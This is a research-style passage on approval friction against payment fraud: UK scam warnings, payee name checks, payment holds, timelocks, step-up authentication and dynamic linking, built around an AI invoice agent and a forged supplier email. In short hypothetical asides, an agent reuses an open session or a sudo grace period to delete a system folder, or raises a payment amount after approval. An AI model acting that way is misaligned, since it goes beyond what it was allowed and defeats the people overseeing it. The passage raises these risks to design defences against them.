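Pointing-and-calling and read-back both make people state specific information, such as a signal's colour or a heading, instead of just agreeing. Train drivers call out what the signal shows, and pilots repeat the controller's instruction so that the controller can check it. Surgical teams, however, can complete much of a checklist by saying yes. This may be why the evidence for checklists is weaker, but railways and air traffic control also differ from hospitals in training and discipline, and no experiment has separated these causes.

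An ordinary approval prompt resembles a read-back in which the agent takes the pilot's role. The agent states what it is about to do and the manager checks for errors, but unlike a controller, the manager often never gave the instruction. A prompt that hides the new account number and asks for the one on file reverses the roles, because the manager states the number and the software checks it. The manager could add the railway gesture by clicking on the account number in the supplier's existing record while saying, "Pay £48,000 to the account ending 2096."

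The manager's sentence is more useful when it includes information the software doesn't have, such as what the supplier did for the money. A colleague who hears it and knows the job could then realize that the work finished last year.

The aviation recordings also suggest keeping each request short, so the manager should confirm the change of bank details and the payment separately.

Researchers have tested speaking, pointing and reading back very little with AI agents. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues had people read an action back. The closest test of pointing on a screen, by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, used ordinary software dialogs. Software that compares read-backs has been used on pilots' speech, but there seems to be no published test of it on people approving an agent's actions.

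## Whether scam warnings and payee name checks change a payer's mind

If the finance manager's firm paid the forged invoice, it would be a victim of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending the payment themselves. APP fraud takes about £0.5 billion a year from more than 180,000 UK consumers, according to Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. British banks have spent years adding checks and warnings to stop it.

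Some of these criminals redirect money that the victim meant for someone else, for example by forging an invoice, or by calling as the victim's bank and recommending that they move their savings to a "safe account". Others are the person the victim means to pay, such as an online seller who advertises a laptop they don't have. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), nearly 60% of recent victims had fallen for a purchase fraud, compared with 9% for invoice fraud.

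Authorised push payment (APP) fraud is a hard test of friction because the victim is the real account holder and intends to make the payment, so they can honestly pass the usual checks. The criminal may also be talking to them when the warning appears.

Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* describes a Lloyds Bank customer who lost almost £33,000 in August 2019. A text about a suspicious payment appeared on her phone between two genuine messages from the bank. She rang the number in it, and over the next hour a criminal persuaded her to move her money to a new account. She noticed a fraud warning when she made the first payment, but the criminal quickly dismissed her concerns.

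People may disregard a bank's scam warnings when the fraudster claims to be from a bank, as *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* points out.

### From payee to payment

In a typical UK banking app, a payment to someone new goes through these steps:

1. The payer enters the payee's name, account details and the amount.
2. The bank checks the name against the account.
3. The app may ask what the payment is for, such as buying goods or paying a friend.
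4. The app shows a warning, which may depend on that answer.
5. The payer confirms, and the money usually arrives almost at once.

A fraudster can prepare the victim for these warnings and checks. They might explain in advance why the name won't match, and tell the victim to say they are paying a friend. The app will then show a warning about the wrong type of fraud.

Which? compared banks' scam warnings and found that Barclays, the Co-operative Bank, Nationwide and Santander asked about the type of payment and tailored their warnings to it. Five others, including Lloyds, showed a more general message.

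### What a name check can detect

The UK's name check is called Confirmation of Payee. The payer's bank sends the typed name and account number to the bank that holds the account, which compares the name with its own records. There are three main results:

- **Match:** the name fits the account.
- **Close match:** the name is slightly different, perhaps because of a spelling mistake. The app shows the name on the account so that the payer can check it.
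- **No match:** the name is different, and the app warns that the money may go to someone else. The payer can usually still go ahead.

Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, for euro transfers. It gives the same three main results. Businesses that submit payments in batches can opt out, so a firm might lose the check on the kind of routine payments it would hand to an agent.

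Suppose the finance manager's supplier is Harlow Electrical, and the account in the forged email belongs to someone the fraudster has recruited to receive the money. The manager enters "Harlow Electrical" and the name check returns "no match". This gives the manager new evidence from a record that the fraudster couldn't change through the email.

However, the fraudster could open an account for a company with almost the same name. Or the email could say that the supplier's parent company now collects its payments, so that the manager expects a mismatch. A dishonest laptop seller could simply use an account in their own name. The check would then return a match, which might even reassure the buyer.

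Name checks should be better at catching slips than scams. If the manager mistypes a digit and the number belongs to a stranger, the names will almost certainly differ, and no scammer will be on the phone persuading the manager to ignore the mismatch.

Little public evidence exists on how much money these checks save. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) says Confirmation of Payee aims to reduce misdirected payments and some redirection fraud, and that it covers around 99% of transactions on Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* says the service helps prevent both problems and that over 320 organisations offer it. Both figures describe coverage, and no regulator or research team seems to have published a trial that isolates the checks'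 effect.

Comparing losses before and after the checks began wouldn't show their effect either. The largest banks began introducing them in 2019, the same year many banks signed a code requiring better fraud warnings, so either change could have caused a fall in losses. Confirmation of Payee may well prevent many misdirected payments, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

### An experiment with an easier way out

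Researchers have tested warnings more thoroughly. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, gave UK adults a simulated banking app and three payments to consider: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. For each person, one of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had a financial incentive to make the legitimate payments and avoid the fraudulent one. In total, 8,958 people completed all three tasks.

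The researchers started with an app that resembled those already in use, and tested three changes to it:

- Text warnings stressed what the user could lose.
- New buttons offered to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.
- A risk-based version asked for more information about the payment and showed warnings mainly when the payment looked suspicious.

They tried every combination, which made eight versions of the app. The table shows the results for four of them.

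| Version of the app | People who made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app | 22% | 57% |
| Targeted warnings | No significant change | 65% |
| New buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Targeted warnings and new buttons | 4% | 50% |

The text warnings were much less effective. On their own, they cut the share of people who fell for the fraud by about a fifth, and they had no effect when the scam was a fake tax bill. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who fear legal trouble may worry less about losing money.

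The text warnings also no longer had a significant effect when the fraud came third, but the buttons still worked. With targeted warnings and new buttons, 1% of people fell for a fraud in the third task, compared with 18% of those using the ordinary app. That is encouraging, but people made only three payments in one sitting, so we don't know whether the effect would last over hundreds of payments.

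People spent about the same time on each task with every version, so the buttons don't seem to have worked by giving them more time to think. Akesson and colleagues had expected a clear exit to help people who found it hard to stop the process even though they distrusted the fraudster. If that is right, the buttons helped people act on doubts they already had and may not have changed many minds. Chrome's "Back to safety" button similarly led more people to turn back without greatly improving their understanding of the danger.

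Users generally rated the app with all three protective changes highest, and they found it easy to cancel payments. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, people did best with the designs they liked least. Perhaps an extra button bothers people less than extra effort does.

Targeted warnings and new buttons cut the share of people who paid the fake kitchen invoice from 16% to 3%. That task was the closest to the finance manager's. Designers of approval prompts could easily copy the idea by offering "Ring the supplier first" and "Decide tomorrow" alongside "Approve" and "Reject".

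### How much good business the buttons cost

Akesson and colleagues point out that the best version reduced fraudulent payments far more than legitimate ones. That was true in the experiment, where a third of the payments were fraudulent. In real life, nearly all payments are legitimate, and even a small fall in those adds up. If p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, the number of legitimate payments lost for each fraud prevented is

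0.07 × (1 − p) ÷ (0.18 × p).

The 0.07 and 0.18 are how much legitimate and fraudulent payments fell in the experiment. If a third of payments are fraudulent, the app loses less than one legitimate payment for each fraud it prevents. If one payment in 7,500 is fraudulent, it loses about 2,900 legitimate payments for each fraud it prevents. If the bank uses the design only where one payment in 100 is fraudulent, the app loses 39.

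These numbers are probably too pessimistic. The researchers had told participants that some payments might not be legitimate, which would have made them unusually suspicious. Even with the ordinary app, participants refused or postponed 43% of the legitimate payments. Someone who saves a payment for later can also still make it the next day. But the calculation is still a strong reason to reserve the design for risky payments.

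The experiment also left out the hardest part of APP fraud, a criminal on the phone telling the victim to ignore the warning, as happened to the Lloyds customer. The buttons might give such a victim an excuse to hang up, or the criminal might tell them which button to press.

### Teaching people to spot a scam

Some banks and regulators want warnings to teach people what a scam looks like. Gulesci (2024), in *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, registered a trial to test this with colleagues at Trinity College Dublin and the Central Bank of Ireland. The team planned to give each of 3,000 people one of four versions of a simulated banking app. One is an ordinary app. Two show tips just before the payer confirms, with general tips in one and tips about the type of fraud in that task in the other. The fourth shows a mainly visual warning with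 very little text.

The researchers planned to finish by the end of May 2025 but do not seem to have published any results. They expected to be able to detect a change of 3.53 percentage points, just below the roughly four points that the text warnings achieved in the British experiment, so the study could easily miss a weaker effect.

Tips for spotting scams may not help. *Financial fraud in developing countries* describes an online experiment in Kenya in which common tips made people too cautious and no better at telling scams from genuine messages, partly because official messages often had the warning signs listed in the tips. A genuine supplier's email about a new bank account may look just as suspicious as a forged one.

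Us-Salam, Jose and Kelly (2026), in *Caught in the Net*, found that people in Ireland who knew more about fraud were less likely to have experienced it, but found no such link for general financial knowledge. This fits the idea that teaching people about fraud in particular works, but a survey can't show that the knowledge protected them, because people who are careful with money may also be more inclined to read about fraud.

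### The case for fewer warnings

Axiom Economics argues that banks should show warnings for risky payments and remove them from safe ones, partly to limit fatigue and habituation. Banks could judge the risk from the payee, the amount and the reason for the payment.

Warnings may also come too late. By the time they reach their banking app, some people have already committed to the purchase and want to get the payment over with. Axiom Economics therefore suggests considering earlier warnings, on the marketplace or messaging service where the fraudster finds the victim. For the finance manager, that could mean a warning on the email, before the agent turns it into a tidy payment request.

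The argument for showing warnings only on risky payments is sensible and fits the evidence on habituation from browsers and app stores, but the payment evidence only partly supports it. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, targeting warnings led people to make more legitimate payments. It didn't significantly reduce fraud by itself, although it made the new buttons more effective by about seven percentage points. A bank that only removes warnings from safe payments will probably please its customers, but it shouldn't expect to stop many more frauds unless it also improves what customers see on risky ones.

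Targeting also depends on the bank recognising a risky payment. Participants whose version wrongly flagged legitimate payments made about three percentage points fewer of those payments than participants with the accurate version. The false alarms had no significant effect on how many people fell for fraud. The paper describes no version that missed frauds, the error a bank should worry about most.

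Axiom Economics reviewed existing research and did not run its own trial. It acknowledges that some findings in behavioural economics have failed to replicate, that some nudges have had only small effects, and that researchers know relatively little about how well fraud interventions work outside experiments.

### When a warning protects the bank

A bank may show a warning to limit the refunds it owes, as well as to change the customer's mind. Under a voluntary code that many UK banks signed in 2019, they agreed to refund blameless victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The code required banks to give effective warnings when they identified a risk, and allowed them to refuse a refund if the customer had not taken enough notice.

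Which? found that banks were using this exception against people who could hardly have been expected to act differently. Lloyds refused to refund the customer who had lost almost £33,000. It argued that she hadn't done enough to check the text and the caller, and had authorised the payments despite "specific warnings" that Lloyds would never ask customers to move money to other banks. Which? replied that she had no reason to think the text was fake, and that Lloyds hadn't explained what she should have done.

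A scam warning that every customer ignores could save a bank more money than one that works. Suppose 100 customers each lose £1,000 to scams, and the bank would normally refund them all.

- One warning persuades nobody, but gives the bank grounds to refuse 40 refunds. It saves the bank £40,000 and the customers nothing.
- Another warning stops 20 of the frauds but gives the bank no grounds to refuse the other refunds. It saves the bank £20,000, and 20 people avoid being robbed.

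A bank that considered only its own costs would choose the useless warning. Banks also care about their reputation, and some surely want to protect their customers. But the code gave them a reason to show warnings widely and little reason to find out whether anyone read them. Which? wanted banks to produce evidence that their warnings worked, and thought refusing refunds was hard to justify without it.

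### How the refund rules changed

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a warning, unless the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to avoid. Which? had opposed making attention to warnings part of the standard customers must meet.

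The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) makes the exception much narrower than the old one. The firm must prove that the customer was grossly negligent, meaning that they showed a significant degree of carelessness. It cannot rely on a "boilerplate" warning or one that appears with most payments of the same type. The warning must be specific to the customer, the payment and the type of scam, and must clearly convey how likely the firm thinks the payment is to be fraudulent.

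A customer who goes ahead with a payment after a good warning isn't automatically grossly negligent. The firm has to consider how certain the warning sounded, how complex the scam was and whether the criminal had manipulated the customer. It should also ask whether it ought to have stopped the payment itself.

Under these rules, the useless warning in the example would save the bank nothing. The bank now gains mainly by preventing fraud, although the receiving firm gets half the saving. Frontier Economics found that around 15 firms had changed their customer messages and warnings since April 2023, and that some were testing different designs for different scams. Some of these changes might have happened without the new rules.

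Firms now rarely refuse claims for lack of care. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they rejected 3% of claims on this ground in the first year. The Lloyds customer would have a much stronger case today, because the scam was elaborate and the criminal was talking to her as she paid.

Firms still differ a great deal, however. Frontier Economics found that most of the larger ones refused less than 1% of claims for lack of care, or none at all, while one refused 32%. Among firms that used the exception, the most common reason was that the customer hadn't answered the firm's questions after the fraud, not that they had ignored a warning. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consider whether firms need more guidance, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap*.

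Generous refunds could make customers less careful, but the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) has seen no indication that people have become significantly less cautious. It judges this partly from the number of claims that firms reject, which also depends on how strict the firms are. Most people also can't have adjusted their behaviour to the refund policy yet, because only about a quarter of UK adults in the regulator's survey thought they had heard of it.

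The finance manager's firm may not get its £48,000 back. The only businesses the rules protect are those with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, and a company with both a finance manager and a finance director may well be too big to qualify.

The company that sells the invoice agent could have the same mixed motives as the banks did. If a payment goes wrong, its records will show that the manager saw a request and clicked "approve". A prompt on every payment would produce that record with little effort, even if nobody read the prompts. The regulator's test for bank warnings would work well here too. A prompt should count against the manager only if it explained what was suspicious about that particular payment.

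## Whether delays work by changing minds or by letting others step in

A scam warning has to work in the few seconds before the payer presses confirm, but a hold gives everyone longer. If the bank holds the finance manager's £48,000 until Tuesday, the manager may have doubts overnight and cancel. Or the manager may stay convinced while somebody else, such as the bank's fraud team or the real supplier, discovers the forgery and stops the payment. Banks and regulators tend to hope for both, but the two take different amounts of time and depend on different people knowing that the payment is waiting.

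### Seconds, hours and days

Here is a rough guide to what each length of hold allows.

| Length | What the payer might do | What someone else might do |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Reread the request | Very little, though software can check the account |
| An hour | Calm down, or ring the supplier | A fraud analyst can ring the payer |
| A day | Sleep on it, or mention it to a colleague | The supplier can answer a query |
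| Several days | Not much more, unless new facts arrive | Banks and police can look into the receiving account |

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment was long enough to help because participants already had the photograph in front of them. A manager who has believed a forged email usually needs new information, and the time that takes depends on how quickly the supplier can be reached by phone.

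A short hold can also end too soon. A criminal spent about an hour persuading the Lloyds customer who lost almost £33,000, so a ten-minute hold would probably have ended while she was still under pressure.

A delay can start before anyone tries to pay. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a guide for governments, cites Mexico and Brazil as examples of countries introducing a minimum wait between adding a new payee and sending the first transfer. In the invoice example, the wait would begin when the agent changed the supplier's bank details, and payments to existing accounts would go through as usual. A fraudster could get round this by sending the new details a week before the invoice.

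Some delays work even when the approver doesn't reconsider. Bank time locks made it pointless to kidnap the cashier, and Apple's security delay gives the owner of a stolen iPhone time to act.

### Four business days in Britain

British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take up to four business days over a suspicious one. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, explains the conditions:

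- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the payment results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order.
- It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank, to decide whether to pay.
- It must pay as soon as it has established that it should, even if some of the four days are left.

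If the finance manager ordered the payment on Monday, the bank would need grounds for a delay by the end of Tuesday and could hold the money until the end of Friday, assuming no public holidays.

The grounds have to rest on facts rather than speculation. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but isn't necessarily suspicious, so a £48,000 payment to a new account might not be enough. A failed name check, or a report linking the account to another fraud, would make the case much stronger.

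The bank must also tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the payer needs to provide, unless the law forbids this or the bank comes to suspect the payer of taking part. It must cover interest and charges that the delay causes, including a late-payment fee, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

Some respondents to the consultation worried that if a bank refused a payment, a customer who had come to trust the fraudster could send the money through another firm. In response, the FCA made clear that the bank may also try to dissuade the customer from paying by another route. Changing the customer's mind therefore still matters after the bank has decided to refuse the payment, because the bank controls only the accounts it holds.

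Respondents also pointed out that banks had no legal framework or shared system for exchanging information about a delayed payment when the customer submits it. The FCA encourages banks to do so within data protection law but doesn't require it. This seriously weakens a hold meant to let others step in, since the receiving bank may know that the supposed supplier's account is three days old.

The manager's firm may not get this protection, because businesses too large to count as micro-enterprises can agree with their bank that the delay rules won't apply to them.

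### Twenty-four hours in Singapore

Singapore's major banks use a simpler trigger, described in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025*. It applies to current and savings accounts holding at least S$50,000. When a transaction would bring total withdrawals within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with later transactions from the account.

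The association calls the delay a "cognitive break", according to finews.asia's *Singapore Banks Roll Out New Safeguards*. The process fits that description. Fintech News Singapore reports that the bank notifies the customer, and the held transfer goes through automatically when the time is up unless the customer cancels it. A Singaporean hold can begin and end without anyone investigating, whereas the British rule requires the bank to suspect fraud and make enquiries.

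The banks exempt recurring payments and bills to recognised organisations, and customers can verify an urgent transfer at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone. Customers can't opt out of the hold, according to OCBC's *Safety and Security*. After the hold began, readers wrote to *The Straits Times* to complain about delays to genuine payments. One questioned holding transfers to a customer's own account at another bank, Fintech News Singapore reports.

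A rule based on the share of the balance being sent catches someone who is sending away their savings but can easily miss a forged invoice. The £48,000 payment would trigger it only if the firm had less than £96,000 in the account or had already paid out a lot that day.

Singapore also has a much stronger measure for likely victims who won't be persuaded, which lets police order banks to restrict their accounts. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* describes these orders as a last resort that lasts 30 days and can be renewed up to five times, for about six months in all.

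Police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, two had run to the legal maximum of six months, and police had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk of paying the scammer. Twelve extreme cases don't show how most victims behave. But if some people need protection for six months, a 24-hour cognitive break is unlikely to change their minds, and only someone who can stop the payment can help them.

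Other Singaporean schemes combine the two mechanisms, with an outsider finding the evidence and the victim then reconsidering. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes a two-month operation that averted over S$38 million in potential losses. In a later operation, over 2,700 customers whom police and banks had identified as possible victims received more than 3,300 text alerts, according to CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026). The savings are estimates of what victims would otherwise have lost, with no comparison group to check them against.

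Singapore's total scam losses fell by 17.9% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The hold began between those two periods, but Singapore also introduced other measures in the first half of 2026, including a limit on SIM cards per subscriber in February. Losses to business email compromise, which includes forged supplier emails such as the one in the finance manager's case, almost tripled to S$57.3 million.

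### Holds in the United States

American holds mainly protect older and vulnerable investors. Rule 2165 of FINRA, which oversees brokers, lets a firm hold a payout for 15 business days if it reasonably suspects financial exploitation of such a customer, and for longer if its review supports the suspicion. In 2023, the House of Representatives passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, which would have let mutual funds delay payouts in similar cases, but it had not become law when that Congress ended. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill mainly about who should bear scam losses, had not become law by then either.

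### Why the British fall in fraud can't be credited to holds

The value of scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21%, or £73 million, lower in the year after the refund rules began than in 2023. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date they happened and included only those reported within six months, so that recent scams wouldn't look rarer just because some victims hadn't reported them yet.

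Holds may have contributed to the fall, but many other things changed at the same time. The refund rules began about three weeks before the hold law, which Frontier Economics treated as background and did not evaluate. Of the 23 firms that described their controls, eight had introduced holds or pauses on high-risk payments since April 2023, but 20 had increased in-house monitoring and around 12 were intervening with customers more. Many had also changed their warnings. The new liability applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

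One firm reviewed its fraud controls after realising how much the refund rules might cost. It then added holds, machine-learning models, closer monitoring of incoming payments, clearer name-check messages, more warnings and customer education. Its losses were around 50% below its forecast, but even the firm couldn't work out the effect of the holds from that figure, and the forecast may have been too high.

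Frontier Economics found better evidence that the refund rules as a whole had an effect. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, and so had the most to lose under the new rules, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this difference could be chance, because a firm that has had an unusually bad year will often improve anyway. Even if the refund rules caused all of it, the pattern doesn't show which of the firms' controls worked.

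The added friction fell mainly on riskier payments and customers, such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. People don't seem to have abandoned Faster Payments, since the number of transactions grew by 12% in the first year and their value by 8%. But firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine, so nobody can work out how many genuine payments a bank delays for each fraud it stops. One firm was particularly worried about holds on business payments, which could stop staff from getting paid.

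Some fraud may also have shifted to international scams, which the refund rules don't cover. Losses to these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics couldn't say how much of that increase the rules had caused. If the rules caused all of it, the increase would offset roughly half of the £73 million.

Stepping in early matters because money is hard to recover once it has been sent. In the evaluation, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims. Acting quickly seems to help even after the money has gone. When banks in South Africa set up a joint crisis room to track stolen money, recoveries rose by 30–40%, according to Jones and colleagues.

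### When a pause does change minds

Laboratory experiments can measure reconsideration more directly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Rejection leaves both with nothing, but people often reject low offers. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Grimm and Mengel made people wait about ten minutes before answering. People accepted fewer than a fifth of low offers without the delay and well over half after it.

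Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz tested a 24-hour wait in *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015). The wait reduced rejections when people played for lottery tickets with large prizes, but not when they played for cash. The effect therefore seems to depend on what is at stake, and a longer wait is not reliably better.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, estimated that laws delaying handgun purchases by a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Some buyers may have cooled off during the wait, but the study did not measure whether they changed their minds, and a waiting period can also give the authorities time to check a buyer's background.

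A pause probably helps most when anger or panic is driving the decision and will fade by itself, as with a customer who has just heard that criminals are emptying their account. The finance manager is calm but misled by a forged email, which will look just as convincing a day later.

### Timelocks that leave a change open to inspection

Some blockchain projects use holds almost entirely to let others step in. Software enforces the project's rules, and people who own its tokens vote on changes. A timelock is a program that makes an approved change wait before it takes effect. Compound, a lending project, has used a two-day timelock that works roughly like this:

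1. Token holders approve a change.
2. The timelock records the exact instruction and the earliest time it can run.
3. Anyone can inspect the instruction while it waits.
4. Someone with the necessary authority can cancel it, and users who dislike it can withdraw their money.
5. After the delay, the instruction can run exactly as recorded.

Approval software for agents could usefully copy the second step. If an agent can edit the account number during the hold, the final number may not be the one a colleague checked.

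Giving people time to inspect a change doesn't guarantee that they will find its flaws. In 2021, Compound's token holders approved an update with a bug that let some users claim far too many reward tokens. The update took effect even though the vote and the timelock had given people days to find the bug. The fix then had to go through the same process, which delayed it by about a week.

In 2022, an attacker proposed a change to another project, Beanstalk, that would send its funds to the attacker. The proposal was public for about a day, and nobody stopped it. The attacker then borrowed enough money to control the vote, and approved and ran the change in a single transaction. Beanstalk had a delay before the deciding vote but none between the vote and the change taking effect. A firm would make the same mistake if its agent's payment requests waited a day for a manager's approval but the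 money went out as soon as the manager approved.

### What has to happen while the invoice waits

If the manager never reconsiders, a hold on the £48,000 works only if someone else hears about it, finds new evidence and cancels before the time runs out. The chance of that is

P(stopped) = P(notified) × P(finds evidence in time, if notified) × P(cancels in time, if they find it).

Suppose the firm alerts a colleague in accounts, who notices the alert 90% of the time. The colleague reaches the real supplier in half of those cases and, after learning of the fraud, cancels the payment in time 90% of the time. The hold then stops about 40% of forged invoices. If the alert goes to a shared inbox where people notice it only 10% of the time, the hold stops fewer than 5%. A longer hold would give the supplier more time to answer, but it would help little if nobody had contacted the supplier.

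If the alert contained only the agent's own summary of the invoice, the colleague would know no more than the manager did. The alert should instead include the old and new account numbers, the original email and the supplier's phone number from a record that the agent can't change.

The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. In Singapore, a held payment then goes out automatically. That may be reasonable when a customer is moving their own savings. When a supplier's bank details have changed, it would be safer to hold the money until someone has made the call, even if an honest supplier sometimes has to wait.

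### Telling the two mechanisms apart

A firm could find out which mechanism matters by planting forged requests among its agent's real ones and disabling the transfers they would trigger. Managers would know that such tests happen, but not when. The firm would put each forged request that a manager approved on a one-day hold and randomly assign it one of four treatments.

| | No colleague checks | A colleague rings the supplier |
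|---|---|---|
| Manager isn't asked again | Hold alone | Someone else investigates |
| Manager is asked again the next day | Manager reconsiders | Both |

In the group with both, the manager would have to answer before hearing what the colleague had found. Otherwise, a cancellation prompted by the phone call would look as if the manager had reconsidered. The firm should also record whether managers made their own enquiries during the hold, because a manager who rings the supplier has new evidence as well as time to think.

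In a fifth group, the colleague would call the supplier immediately, and the firm would pay as soon as the supplier confirmed the details. If that caught as many forgeries as the one-day hold, the call would account for the hold's benefit, and most of the waiting would be unnecessary. The firm would also need to include some genuine changes of bank details, to see how many each treatment wrongly cancelled and how long it kept honest suppliers waiting.

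Banks can't ethically let real frauds through to create a control group, but they could learn something from the payments they already delay. The FCA expects them to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they completed or refused it. If a payment was stopped, they could also record who first decided to stop it and what that person had learned since the customer approved it.

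## What re-authentication proves before a sensitive action

A hold gives people time to discover that a payment is fraudulent. Re-authentication deals with a narrower problem, that the person at the keyboard may not be the finance manager. If the manager logs in and then leaves for a meeting, a colleague, a thief or an agent could use the open session, and the accounts system would treat any of them as the manager.

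Step-up authentication requires the user to prove their identity again just before a risky action. The strength of that proof depends on how recent it is, whether it covers one action or many, and whether an agent could have supplied it.

### A login that is too old or too weak

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. After the user logs in, the program receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to each request. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, added a way for a service to turn down a token because of when or how the user logged in. For the invoice, it would work like this:

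1. The agent's software asks the bank to pay £48,000 and attaches the token from the nine o'clock login.
2. The bank's server refuses, with an error called `insufficient_user_authentication` and a list of what it requires.
3. The agent's software sends the manager to a login page, along with those requirements.
4. The manager authenticates again, and the login service issues a new token that records when and how.
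5. The agent's software repeats the request with the new token.
6. The bank's server checks the token and makes the payment.

The bank can require a stronger login, a more recent one, or both. The `acr_values` field lists the kinds of login the bank accepts, such as one with a security key. The `max_age` field sets how many seconds may have passed since the user last responded to a login prompt, which is five in one of the standard's examples.

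Programs often renew their tokens automatically to keep a session going. Renewal doesn't change the recorded login time, so an agent that has worked all morning under a manager's nine o'clock login can't make that login look recent by renewing its token.

The new token records that the manager logged in, but not what they approved. In the standard's example, the program requests a permission called "purchase" without naming anything to buy. Unless the bank adds a further restriction, an agent that gets a fresh token for a £48 stationery order could use it for the £48,000 invoice a few seconds later.

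Bertocci and Campbell point out that a program may do better to keep both tokens, using the old one for routine requests and the new one only where the service requires it. If an agent used a short-lived token for everything, the manager would have to log in repeatedly.

### Five minutes of administrator access

The `sudo` command runs another command with an administrator's powers on Linux and similar systems. It asks for a password, then lets the user run more `sudo` commands without one for five minutes. According to the manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, `sudo` normally keeps a separate record for each terminal, so typing a password in one window doesn't authorize commands in another.

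The five-minute period restarts each time the user runs a command through `sudo`, so someone who runs one every four minutes could work all day after entering their password once. Under the OAuth standard, the time is measured from the user's last authentication, and later activity doesn't reset it.

The grace period is convenient for a person who types several related commands in a row, but it is riskier when an agent shares the terminal. A developer might type the password only to install a program, and the agent could then delete a system folder without another prompt.

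Administrators can change the limit. Setting it to zero makes `sudo` require authentication every time, while a negative number lets the user continue without authenticating again until the session ends. Datadog's security rule *Require Re-Authentication When Using the sudo Command* warns that without re-authentication, users may perform tasks they aren't authorised to do.

### Tying the approval to one payment

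European payment law goes further, through a requirement called dynamic linking. When someone pays online, the bank must normally use strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, and the code must belong to one payment. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the EU rules, sets four conditions:

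- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The law leaves the technology open. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. OneSpan's *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*, from a company that sells such systems, describes a common arrangement. The bank's app shows the payment on the payer's phone, the payer gives a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone calculates a code from the payment data. In simplified form,

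code = f(secret key, amount, payee).

If malware changes the account after the payer has approved the payment, the bank's calculation will no longer match the code, and the payment will fail. It would also fail if an agent got approval to pay £48 and then raised the amount to £48,000.

Dynamic linking can't help if the details are already wrong when the manager sees them. The forged invoice gives the account ending 4471, the phone shows the same account, and the code matches it.

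Batching payments weakens the protection further. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) pointed out that a payer can't practically be made aware of every payee in a large batch. If the agent put all thirty of the day's invoices into one batch, a single fingerprint could approve them all. Changing an account afterwards would invalidate the code, but the manager might never have looked at the account that mattered.

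### Fraud with and without strong authentication

Two European authorities, the EBA and ECB, publish figures that let us compare payments with and without these checks. According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) reached €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% in a year but only about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

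Within the area, card payments made without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it. When the payment went to a firm outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

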